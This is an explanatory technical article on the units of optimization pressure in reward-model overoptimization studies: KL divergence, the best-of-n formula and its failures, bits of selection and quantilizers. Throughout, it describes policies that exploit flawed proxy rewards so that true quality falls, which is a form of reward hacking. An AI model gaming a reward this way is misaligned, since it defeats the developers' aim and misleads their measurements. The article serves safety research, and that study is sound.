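# Units of optimization pressure: KL divergence, bits of selection and sample counts in overoptimization studies

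## What an overoptimization curve plots

An overoptimization curve plots the true quality of an AI system's outputs against how hard somebody has optimized the system on an imperfect measure of quality. The curve typically rises, flattens and then falls, while the score on the imperfect measure keeps rising. It quantifies Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", an adage that goes back to a 1975 article on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart. The horizontal axis is meant to show optimization pressure, which has no obvious unit.

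Most of these curves come from work on language models and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response they prefer, and train a reward model on those preferences. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, the proxy reward. Developers optimize for the proxy reward because asking people to judge every response would cost too much. An experiment also needs a gold reward, a second score that stands in for true quality. Nobody optimizes the gold reward directly; experimenters measure it afterwards to see what the optimization did. Overoptimization is the regime in which the gold reward falls as the proxy reward rises.

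In this literature, a policy is a model regarded as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Optimization starts from a reference policy, usually a model that developers have trained to imitate human demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from this model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This process repeats many times.

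Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show answers that best-of-n picked for the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A single draw gives a rambling answer about mussels. The best of 10 draws is "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 is a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 is a pothole, and its gold reward of 0.55 is the highest of these answers. Gold reward does not follow a clean curve on this one question, but its rise and fall appears once the experimenters average over many questions.

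Not every imperfect proxy produces a fall in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does, so best-of-n under it cannot cause a systematic decline. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied small simulated decision problems such as grid worlds, where they could compute everything, and found a drop in true reward in 19.3% of their experiments. That percentage depends on how they mixed random reward functions to make their proxies, so it can't be used as an estimate for language models. A curve that only rises may mean that the proxy is harmless or that the axis stops too early to show a fall.

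### KL divergence

The usual horizontal axis is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the optimized policy and the reference policy. Write π(y) for the probability of response y under the optimized policy and π₀(y) for its probability under the reference policy. Then

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

where the sum runs over all possible responses to a prompt. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, the number of times more likely the response has become. KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over the responses that the optimized policy actually gives, and experimenters then average again over prompts. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one nat is about 1.443 bits.

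Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each with probability 0.5. After optimization the policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, so A has become 1.8 times as likely and B 0.2 times as likely. The divergence is

0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats,

or 0.531 bits.

Swapping the two policies gives a different number:

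0.5 × ln (0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln (0.5 / 0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats,

or 0.737 bits. KL divergence is asymmetric, then, and not a distance in the everyday sense (though papers often call it one). Overoptimization studies use the first direction, with the optimized policy in front. The choice matters most at the extremes. If the optimized policy always answers A, the first direction gives ln 2, exactly one bit, while the reverse direction is infinite, because the reference policy still produces a response that the optimized policy never does. The first direction becomes infinite only when the optimized policy can give a response that was impossible under the reference policy.

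OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from April 2022, gives a simple example of why KL divergence can count as an amount of optimization. Suppose one draws from the reference policy until a response lands in some chosen set, and keeps that response. The KL divergence of this procedure is minus the logarithm of the set's probability, so requiring a one-in-a-thousand kind of response gives a divergence of ln 1000, about 6.9 nats. A rarer set gives a larger divergence, which is roughly what "optimizing harder" ought to mean. But the formula does not include reward, so requiring responses that begin with an unusual letter gives the same divergence as requiring excellent ones, if the two are equally rare.

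### The experiment that later studies copy

Overoptimization is hard to measure because human judgement is expensive. A curve needs gold rewards at many levels of optimization pressure, and each point takes a great many labels because neighbouring points differ only slightly. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with a large reward model.

Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and they treated its output as the truth by definition. The policy was a GPT-3-style model with 1.2 billion parameters in most of the experiments, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred, with no noise. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The experimenters held out 10% of them to check how well the proxies had learned and kept 90,000 for training. On these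 they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (They also trained two smaller ones, which did hardly better than chance, and left them out.)

Then they optimized against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by PPO, and recorded both rewards as the optimization pressure rose. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, so all the curves start from the same point. They ran nearly all the PPO experiments without the usual penalty on KL divergence, and so without an explicit constraint keeping the policy near its starting point. Best-of-n went up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. The horizontal axis was KL divergence on a square-root scale, and they fitted a short formula to each method's curve.

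As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, this design captures the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model but not the mismatch between the gold model and what people want. A policy at the peak of the curve could therefore already be exploiting flaws in the gold model. The perfectly consistent labels are also unrealistic, since human annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment with openly available models, flipped 25% of the labels to reflect this disagreement, and found that optimizing against a single proxy still led to overoptimization.

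Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used the same setup at a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They still measured optimization effort by KL divergence. They drew 8,192 responses for each test prompt, which limits best-of-n to about 8 nats.

### Three jobs for the horizontal axis

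Studies can plot gold reward against several measures other than KL divergence. The simplest are the sample count n for best-of-n and the number of training steps for reinforcement learning. Another is the proxy reward itself, which the optimizer directly increases. Bits of selection measure how rare an outcome is, calculated as minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of reference outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Which measure is adequate depends on how the reader wants to use the curve, and there are three common uses.

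The least demanding use of a pressure measure is to put runs of one optimizer in order, from less pressure to more. Any quantity that rises steadily with pressure will do, and the spacing hardly matters. For best-of-n, that quantity is n, which is exact and needs no computation. For reinforcement learning, it can be training steps or KL divergence, because Gao and colleagues found that KL rose almost without interruption during training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the same curve can have either on its horizontal axis. Step counts are no longer comparable once the settings change, because a higher learning rate or a weaker KL penalty takes the policy further in the same number of steps. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) goes slightly beyond ordering by comparing several reward models at equal n and treating the pressure on each as equal.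 That is reasonable as long as the optimizer and the reference policy stay fixed.

In a real deployment there is no gold reward to consult, so anyone who wants to stop before it declines has to predict where it will peak. This requires the peak to stay at about the same place on the axis when other things change, which it sometimes does. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, and gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) tried several loss functions that train on a fixed set of preferences and also found the peaks at similar KL levels. OpenAI gave a rough figure for settings such as summarization, where reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

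That figure does not apply generally, because changing the proxy moves the peak. Aouad and colleagues derive from an idealized model that the KL budget, the upper limit on the divergence, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, so ten times the data would support about 2.3 more nats. (Their reported fits test the height of the peak, not its position.) A far larger discrepancy appears in *Better Call Reward* (2026), which follows a legal reasoning model through reinforcement learning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The approximate KL divergence at step 45 was 0.007 nats. The accuracies are rough because there were only 84 held-out questions, and the KL values come from training batches, but a developer who expected accuracy to start falling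 near 10 nats would have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

Sample count and proxy reward are no more reliable for prediction. The number of samples needed to reach the peak can differ from one proxy to another. A proxy reward of 1.0 is meaningful only on the scale of the reward model that produced it. Gao and colleagues also could not find a satisfactory formula for how proxy reward grows with KL.

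A unit of optimization pressure is hardest to choose when comparing different optimizers, because it must mean the same thing for each. Sample count doesn't work because a PPO run has no n, and training steps don't work because best-of-n has none. KL divergence seems the natural candidate because it requires only a shared reference policy and output probabilities that one can compute or estimate. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) chose it for this reason in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They compared online training, in which the policy learns from responses it has just generated, with offline training on a fixed dataset, and treated KL divergence from the reference policy as each method's optimization budget. On four datasets, online training generally performed better at equal KL, and it also reached a higher peak. *Mitigating Reward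 Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses the same notion of an optimization budget, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new algorithm with PPO on a plot of reward against KL.

Of the two findings of Tang and colleagues, only the second depends on the unit of the horizontal axis. The first is that online training reaches a higher peak than offline training, which would remain true however the horizontal axis was relabelled. The second is that online training does better at the same KL divergence, which holds only if a nat of offline training is equivalent to a nat of online training. Gao and colleagues had advised against reading KL in this way, because reinforcement learning in their experiments used far more of it than best-of-n for a similar effect. Coste and colleagues found the same disparity. Their best-of-n curves stop at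 about 8.4 nats while their PPO curves run to 150, and they warn readers that the two scales differ.

KL is widely applicable because it adds up every change in the policy, but this is also a problem, since some changes don't matter to the reward. If training shifts the model's tone in a way that the reward model ignores, KL grows and neither reward changes. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour substantially with little increase in KL. Successive checkpoints of a single run usually accumulate irrelevant changes along with relevant ones, so KL still puts them in the right order. But two different optimizers can accumulate irrelevant changes at quite different rates.

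## From sample count to KL divergence in best-of-n sampling

Experimenters seldom measure the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling. They calculate it from the sample count instead:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

This formula does not depend on the language model, the prompt or the reward model, so the calculated divergence for best-of-64 sampling is 3.17 nats in every experiment that uses it. But the formula is exact only under an assumption about the reference policy and the reward, and when that assumption fails, the true divergence can be several nats smaller.

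The formula goes back to a footnote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020). To test which automatic scores still pick good summaries under heavy selection, Stiennon and colleagues took the best of up to 2,048 summaries by each score and had human judges evaluate the winners. The footnote states the formula without deriving it. OpenAI's 2022 post on Goodhart's law, by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, repeated the formula, and Hilton gave the derivation in a separate note. Gao and colleagues then used the formula to calculate the horizontal axis of all their best-of-n curves, and later studies did the same.

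### Where the formula comes from

Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the proxy rewards, so the derivation can use ranks instead of scores. Let u be a response's rank, defined as the share of reference responses with a lower proxy reward.

Suppose for now that no two responses tie and that each has negligible probability. One draw from the reference policy is then equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1, so the rank has a constant density of 1. For example, a tenth of draws land in the top tenth.

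Now draw n responses and keep the best. The winner's rank is below u only if all n draws rank below u, which happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank:

n · u^(n−1)

Because the reference density is 1, this expression is also the density ratio. With n = 4, the best response becomes four times as likely as before, a median response half as likely, and a response at the 25th percentile one-sixteenth as likely. No response can become more than n times as likely.

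The logarithm of the density ratio is log n + (n−1) · log u, and the KL divergence is its average over winners. Only log u varies from one winner to another, and its average is

∫₀¹ n · u^(n−1) · log u du = −1/n

Putting −1/n in place of log u gives log n − (n−1)/n.

Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n from the original distribution. OpenAI's post remarks that log n alone would be a natural guess, since keeping the best of n is roughly like drawing from the top 1/n of the distribution. Sampling only from the top 1/n does give a divergence of exactly log n. But when n is large, all n draws miss the top 1/n about 37% of the time, and the best sample then comes from further down. This lowers the divergence by almost one nat.

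The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.00 for n = 60,000. Once n is large, every tenfold increase adds only about 2.3 nats, so reaching a higher KL divergence soon requires a very large number of samples. Gao and colleagues chose their equation for gold reward using runs of up to 1,000 samples, then tested its prediction at 60,000, a sixtyfold increase that added about four nats.

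### When the same response comes up twice

OpenAI's post warns that the formula needs a distribution with no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. No language model strictly meets this condition, because a model gives each possible response some positive probability, and that response takes up a stretch of the rank scale as wide as its probability. The formula can still be a very good approximation, provided that the n draws are nearly always different responses with different scores.

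Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. In the derivation, the density n · u^(n−1) rises with rank u. But if one response covers a stretch of the rank scale, best-of-n cannot favour the upper end over the lower end, because both ends are the same response. The actual density ratio is therefore the average of n · u^(n−1) across the stretch. This averaging flattens the distribution and can only reduce its KL divergence from the reference.

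Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved the same bound differently. The divergence between the distribution of the largest of n exponentially distributed random numbers and that of a single such number is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. An order-preserving function can turn these numbers into rewards, and by the data processing inequality, applying the same function to two distributions never increases the divergence between them. Equality holds if the function loses no information, which requires continuously distributed rewards and a different reward for every response. Beirami and colleagues had assumed that no two responses share a reward, but Mroueh's version also covers ties, as long as the choice among tied responses follows the reference policy.

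The simplest case where the formula fails is a model with two equally likely outputs, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. Best-of-n gives the worse output only if all n samples are that output, which has probability 1/2^n. At n = 4 the true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. By n = 64 best-of-n almost always gives the better output, so the true divergence has levelled off at about log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 and keeps growing without limit as n increases.

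How far the formula can be wrong depends on how likely repeats are. If no response has probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most

2n(n−1)δ

When δ is one in a million, the bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats at n = 64, but at n = 1,000 it is almost 2 nats, too weak to be much use. They also prove a sharper version, which replaces δ with the probability that two independent draws are identical. Since n draws make n(n−1)/2 pairs, the sharper bound is four times the expected number of identical pairs, and experimenters can count such pairs.

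The formula is usually accurate for long responses because each possible response is very improbable. For example, a response of 100 tokens (word fragments), each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The formula can be too high for short answers and for prompts that the model nearly always answers in the same words. Beirami and colleagues tested it with four hand-picked prompts on Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, using the likelihood of the response as the reward. For prompts like "What is the capital of France?", the formula's estimate was already well above the true KL divergence at around 20 samples. They found similar trends when they rewarded brevity instead.

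If the best available response has probability ε under the reference policy, the divergence can never exceed −log ε, because no response's probability grows by a larger factor than the best one's, and that factor is at most 1/ε. Once n is much larger than 1/ε, the formula's error grows roughly as log(nε). The divergence also need not approach its upper limit smoothly. In one constructed example with five outputs, the best has a probability of 0.0001 and the other four share the rest equally. As n increases, the formula keeps rising, but the actual divergence stalls near 1.4 nats, where best-of-n has settled on the second-best output, and climbs again only as n approaches 10,000 and the best output starts to appear.

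Beirami and colleagues describe published curves of reward against KL as conservative, because best-of-n obtains its reward at a smaller divergence than the plots show. That is the right reading for judging how efficient best-of-n is. But a KL budget read off the peak of a best-of-n curve will be too large, because the true peak is at a smaller divergence than the plotted one. This error matters when the budget is enforced on another optimizer using a measured KL divergence.

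For cases in which repeats are likely, the same paper offers an estimator. It uses ε, the probability of the winning response under the reference policy:

d(ε) = (1−ε)^n · [log n + (n−1) · log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)^n] · log{[1 − (1−ε)^n] / ε}

The expression d(ε) is the exact divergence for a reference policy whose best response has probability ε and whose other responses are each vanishingly rare. The factor (1−ε)^n is the probability that the best response never appears in n draws. When nε is small, d(ε) is close to the standard formula log n − (n−1)/n, and when nε is large, it is close to −log ε.

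If ε is the probability of the model's best possible response, d(ε) is a proven upper bound on the KL divergence. Nobody knows that response in practice, so Beirami and colleagues use the probability of the winning response instead and average d(ε) over repeated runs. They conjecture that this average is also an upper bound, which tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests support but they have not proved. In the two-output example at n = 4, the estimator gives 0.50 nats, much closer to the true 0.46 than the formula's 0.64. The estimate can be noisy when a rare top response appears in only some runs.

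### Pass/fail rewards

Tied scores can make the formula inaccurate even if the model never writes the same response twice. Developers who train models on mathematics or programming often replace the reward model with a checker that gives a score of 1 if the answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. With these scores, known as verifiable rewards, a thousand different solutions to a problem can have only two possible values, so many of them tie.

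Suppose that a share p of reference responses passes and that best-of-n chooses at random among tied responses. It returns a failing response only if all n draws fail, so it returns a passing one with probability q = 1 − (1−p)^n. Within each group the responses keep their relative probabilities. Every passing response becomes q/p times as likely, every failing one (1−q)/(1−p) times as likely, and the divergence is

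KL = q · log(q/p) + (1−q) · log[(1−q)/(1−p)]

As n grows, q approaches 1 and the divergence approaches −log p, which is 4.61 nats for a pass rate of 1%. The table compares the formula with the exact values, all in nats. The column for p = 0.5 repeats the two-output example.

| n | log n − (n−1)/n | Exact, p = 0.5 | Exact, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 1.50 |
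| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 4.60 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.69 | 4.61 |

The formula is badly wrong in the last column even at n = 4, where repeats are not a problem. With a pass rate of 1%, four draws all fail 96% of the time, and best-of-4 then returns an ordinary failing response, so the policy has hardly moved. The estimator of Beirami and colleagues does not fix this, because it uses the probability of the individual winning response rather than the probability of the whole passing group, which is what matters here. For a long solution, the individual probability is tiny, and the estimator returns 5.91 nats at n = 1,000, as the formula does.

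The limit −log p is also the smallest KL divergence from the reference that a policy can have if it passes every time. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the policy with this minimum divergence is the reference policy restricted to passing responses, which is the policy that best-of-n with a pass/fail reward approaches as n grows. Other policies can score equally well with much higher divergence. In Dymetman's toy example, three of five responses pass, with a combined probability of 0.5 under the reference, and the restricted policy lies 0.69 nats from the reference. A policy that always gives the one passing response with a reference probability of 0.1 also passes every time, but it lies 2.30 nats away.

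A pass/fail proxy also changes what an overoptimization curve can look like. On a single prompt, more draws only raise the chance that the selected response passes. Average gold reward therefore moves steadily from the average over all responses towards the average over passing ones, then levels off. An average over many prompts can still rise at small n and fall at large n, for instance if the checker is sound on problems that the model often solves and misleading on those it rarely solves.

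Instead of fixing n, one can keep drawing until a response passes, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If each draw passes with probability p, this takes 1/p draws on average, and the KL divergence is exactly −log p, as it is for any procedure that draws until it hits a chosen set. They also give a way to estimate the divergence without knowing p. If the first pass comes on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate. For example, the estimate is 1.5 nats if the first pass comes on the third draw and zero if it comes on the first.

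The same reasoning extends to scores with a handful of levels, such as a rating from 1 to 10. Let F_k be the share of reference responses that score k or lower. Best-of-n returns a response with score k with probability F_k^n − F_(k−1)^n, and the divergence is

KL = Σ_k [F_k^n − F_(k−1)^n] · log{[F_k^n − F_(k−1)^n] / [F_k − F_(k−1)]}

If 5% of responses receive a 10, no amount of sampling can take the divergence beyond 3.0 nats.

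The KL divergence has to be calculated for each prompt separately and then averaged. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 50% and the other half 1%. The limiting divergences are 0.69 and 4.61 nats, which average 2.65. Using the overall pass rate of 25.5% instead would give only 1.37. A prompt on which the model never passes contributes zero, since best-of-n returns the same kind of failure as a single sample would.

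### One pool of samples for every n

The vertical axis shows the average gold reward of the selected response at each n. The obvious way to estimate it is to draw n responses, select the one with the highest proxy reward, record its gold reward, and repeat until the average settles. At n = 1,000, each repetition uses 1,000 responses to produce one gold reward, and none of those responses is reused to estimate the average at n = 500.

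In *WebGPT*, a paper on a version of GPT-3 that searches the web before it answers, Nakano and colleagues (2021) gave a better way to estimate the expected gold reward of best-of-n sampling. They draw a single pool of N responses, with N at least as large as the largest n. They then consider every possible subset of n responses, select the response with the highest proxy score in each, and average the gold rewards of the selected responses. Each subset gives an unbiased estimate, so the average over all subsets is also unbiased.

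There is no need to go through the subsets. Sort the pool from the lowest proxy reward to the highest. The response in position i wins a subset only if the other n−1 members all come from the i−1 positions below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, it wins C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) subsets. The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the gold rewards in which position i has the weight

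C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

If a pool of four responses has gold rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, in order of rising proxy reward, the estimated gold reward for n = 1 is 0.45, because all weights are equal. For n = 2 the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives 0.53. For n = 3 they are 0, 0, 1/4 and 3/4, which gives 0.45 again. For n = 4 only the response with the highest proxy reward counts, which gives 0.3. The estimates rise and then fall, as in an overoptimization curve, but a curve based on four responses is very unreliable.

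The weights also show where such a curve is weakest. The top response in the pool always has weight n/N. At n = N the estimate for a prompt rests on a single response, and at half that n the same response still supplies half the weight. A pool several times larger than the largest n avoids this. Neighbouring points on the curve share nearly all their data as well, so a smooth line is no evidence of a precise one. (The binomial coefficients overflow ordinary arithmetic for large pools. It is easier to start from n/N at the top and multiply by (i−n)/(i−1) at each step down from position i.)

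Nakano and colleagues used the method to predict how people would rate best-of-n answers. A second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data, stood in for the gold reward. The predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64, but Nakano and colleagues expected them to become too optimistic at larger n, when selection would start to exploit the second model's errors too. Gao and colleagues used the same estimator for both proxy and gold rewards at every n below their maximum.

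### Computing the axis

For a best-of-n curve, then, the whole calculation runs as follows.

1. For each prompt, draw N responses from the reference policy, with N several times the largest n on the plot.
2. Score every response with the proxy and the gold reward, and sort the pool by proxy reward, putting tied responses in random order.
3. At each n, compute the weighted averages of both rewards and then average over prompts.
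4. If nearly all scores in a pool differ, place the point at log n − (n−1)/n nats. If the proxy has only a few levels, use the exact sum for each prompt and average the results.
5. Count the identical pairs of responses in each pool, average over prompts, and multiply by 4n(n−1)/[N(N−1)]. The result estimates the most by which the formula can exceed the true average divergence, provided that different responses have different scores.
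6. Obtain error bars by resampling whole prompts, since the points for one prompt are not independent.

In step 5, for example, suppose 200 pools of 1,000 responses contain 20 identical pairs in total, or 0.1 per pool. The formula could then overestimate the KL divergence by about 0.4 nats at n = 1,000, but by at most 0.004 nats at n = 100. Step 4 is less precise when passes are rare. At a pass rate of 1%, a pool of 1,000 contains about ten passes, and chance variation in that number shifts −log p by roughly 0.3 nats either way.

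Identical responses and tied top scores are the clearest signs that the formula does not apply. A less obvious sign is a curve on which both rewards level off while the KL divergence calculated from the formula keeps rising. There may be no better responses left to sample, in which case the actual divergence has almost stopped growing and the flat stretch should shrink to nearly a single point. Tie-breaking can also affect the divergence. Keeping the first of several tied draws adds no further selection, but code that sorts candidates by length beforehand also selects for length, which increases the divergence.

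Sampling settings matter because the formula measures divergence from the distribution that produced the draws. If the draws came from a model at reduced temperature, which concentrates probability on likely tokens, the formula does not give the divergence from the same model at normal temperature. Reducing the temperature also makes repeated draws more common.

Variants of best-of-n need their own KL calculations. Beirami and colleagues derive separate bounds for choosing a response block by block instead of all at once. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* derives bounds for a version that replaces the strict maximum with a softer choice among the draws. A model fine-tuned to imitate best-of-n winners is a new policy, so developers have to use its own output probabilities to measure its divergence.

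## Measuring selection in bits

Bits of selection depend only on how high an output's reward ranks among outputs from the reference policy. If one in a thousand reference responses would get at least as high a reward as a given response, that response has about 10 bits of selection, whatever its wording or tone. Changes in a policy that don't affect the reward therefore don't change the number of bits, though they can change the KL divergence.

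The measure comes from *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. He wanted a number for how far any process, whether a human planner or a chess program, pushes events towards outcomes that rank high in its preferences. The recipe is to rank all possible outcomes, find the share that are at least as good as the one reached, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

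bits(x) = −log₂ P₀(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here P₀ is the baseline, the probability distribution over outcomes without optimization. When the number of outcomes is finite, the simplest baseline treats them all as equally likely, and the share can then be found by counting.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposals, gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, a share of 1/4, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit and the worst zero. Altair explains in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) that each further bit halves the remaining probability. A one-in-a-million outcome scores 19.9 bits.

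The share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved includes all ties. Altair orders the results of three coin flips by the number of heads. Three heads come up in one of the eight sequences, which gives 3 bits. At least two heads come up in four of the eight, so two heads score 1 bit. One head scores 0.19 bits, and no heads scores zero. With a pass/fail reward, every failing response scores zero and every passing response scores −log₂ p bits, where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 1%, that is 6.64 bits, or 4.61 nats, which is also the value that the KL divergence of best-of-n approaches as n grows.

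A policy gives many different responses, so its score is the average over the responses it gives.

### Three counts of bits for one best-of-n run

"10 bits of optimization" in a best-of-n run could refer to at least three quantities, even if there are no ties.

Selection in best-of-n sampling can be measured in bits in three ways. The first is log₂ n, the number of bits needed to identify the winning draw in a list of n draws. The second is the KL divergence, which equals [ln n − (n−1)/n] / ln 2 bits. The third is the average score on Yudkowsky's measure, with the reference policy as the baseline and draws ranked by proxy reward.

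A response's score in nats is −ln v, where v is the share of reference responses that are at least as good as it. For a single random draw, v is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The score exceeds t when v is below e^(−t), which happens with probability e^(−t). The score of a random draw therefore follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 nat, and the score of best-of-n is the largest of n such scores.

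The average of that maximum is easiest to see with light bulbs. Exponential lifetimes have no memory: a bulb that has burned for an hour has the same life ahead of it as a new one. Switch on n bulbs that each last one hour on average. The first failure comes after 1/n hours on average, the next takes a further 1/(n−1) hours because n−1 bulbs remain, and so on until the last bulb burns alone for one more hour. The longest lifetime therefore averages

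H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

This sum is the n-th harmonic number, H_n, and dividing it by ln 2 gives the average score in bits. For n = 4, H_n is 2.083 and the average score is 3.01 bits.

The table compares the three quantities. Its last column is for a different procedure, which picks at random from the top 1/n of the reference distribution.

| n | log₂ n | KL of best-of-n, in bits | Average score, best-of-n | Average score, random pick from top 1/n |
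|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 3.01 | 3.44 |
| 64 | 6.00 | 4.58 | 6.84 | 7.44 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 8.52 | 10.80 | 11.41 |
| 60,000 | 15.87 | 14.43 | 16.71 | 17.32 |

In the first row, a single draw with no selection scores 1.44 bits on average, because any outcome better than the worst one scores above zero. An axis that plots average scores therefore starts at 1.44 bits instead of zero.

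For large n, the gaps between the columns become nearly constant. The average score of best-of-n is about 0.83 bits above log₂ n, the KL divergence is about 1.44 bits below it, and each doubling of n adds roughly one bit to all three. Confusing the units then shifts a curve sideways by up to 2.3 bits without changing its shape much. At small n the error is serious. With four samples, the average score is more than three times the KL divergence. A limit of 3 bits would allow about 4 samples if it refers to the average score, 8 if it refers to log₂ n, and 20 if it refers to KL.

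For other optimizers the average score and the KL divergence can come apart much further, but only in one direction. Changes that the ranking ignores can make KL as large as one likes while the score stays at 1.44 bits. The opposite can't happen. If a policy's average score is s nats and no responses tie, its KL divergence is at least

s − 1 − ln s

This follows because the exponential distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution over positive numbers with a given mean. For example, an average score of 10 bits requires a KL divergence of at least 5.8 bits.

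### Picking at random from the top

The procedure in the table's last column makes every response in the top 1/n exactly n times as likely, so its KL divergence is log n. The lowest possible score for a response picked this way is log₂ n bits, and the average is 1.44 bits higher.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this procedure in a 2016 workshop paper as a design for safer AI agents, which she called quantilizers. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's summary of her work, describes the design as a compromise between imitating people and maximizing a score. The agent starts from a baseline distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from, say, the top 10%, in proportion to their baseline probabilities. An agent told to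 make money on the stock market might find that crashing the market maximizes its score. A quantilizer will seldom do this if people almost never do.

Taylor's guarantee follows from the density ratio. Suppose actions have nonnegative costs that the utility function leaves out. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% makes no action more than 10 times as likely as the baseline does, so its expected cost is at most 10 times the baseline's, even if we don't know which actions are costly. With the top 1%, the factor is 100.

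Best-of-n has the same limit, because it makes no response more than n times as likely. If one reference response in a million does serious damage, best-of-1,000 returns a damaging response at most once in a thousand prompts. But best-of-n makes only the very best response n times as likely, whereas a quantilizer does this for every response in the top 1/n. MIRI reports Taylor's proof that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on harm. In the table, too, the quantilizer's average score is up to 0.6 bits higher for the same limit n.

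The guarantee depends on the baseline, since the quantilizer may take a harmful action up to n times as often as people do. Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One difficulty is that the factors multiply. Over ten decisions, each drawn from the top 10% of actions, a particular sequence can become 10 billion times as likely, so the limit is useless for harm that depends on the whole sequence.

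### What to rank and what to compare it with

Yudkowsky's measure needs a preference ordering and a baseline, and somebody has to choose both.

For the horizontal axis of an overoptimization curve, outputs have to be ranked by proxy reward, because that is the order the optimizer follows. Ranking the same outputs by gold reward gives a different number, which falls when overoptimization sets in. Ten bits of selection on the proxy may amount to three bits on the gold reward, or may bring hardly any true improvement if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under an exponential distribution.

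The number of bits depends only on how outcomes are ranked, so a change of scale that preserves the ranking doesn't affect it. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a forum post about Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the example of a trader who maximizes either dollars or the logarithm of dollars. Both goals rank sums of money identically, so any given sum scores the same number of bits under each. This is an advantage over the raw proxy reward, whose units differ between reward models.

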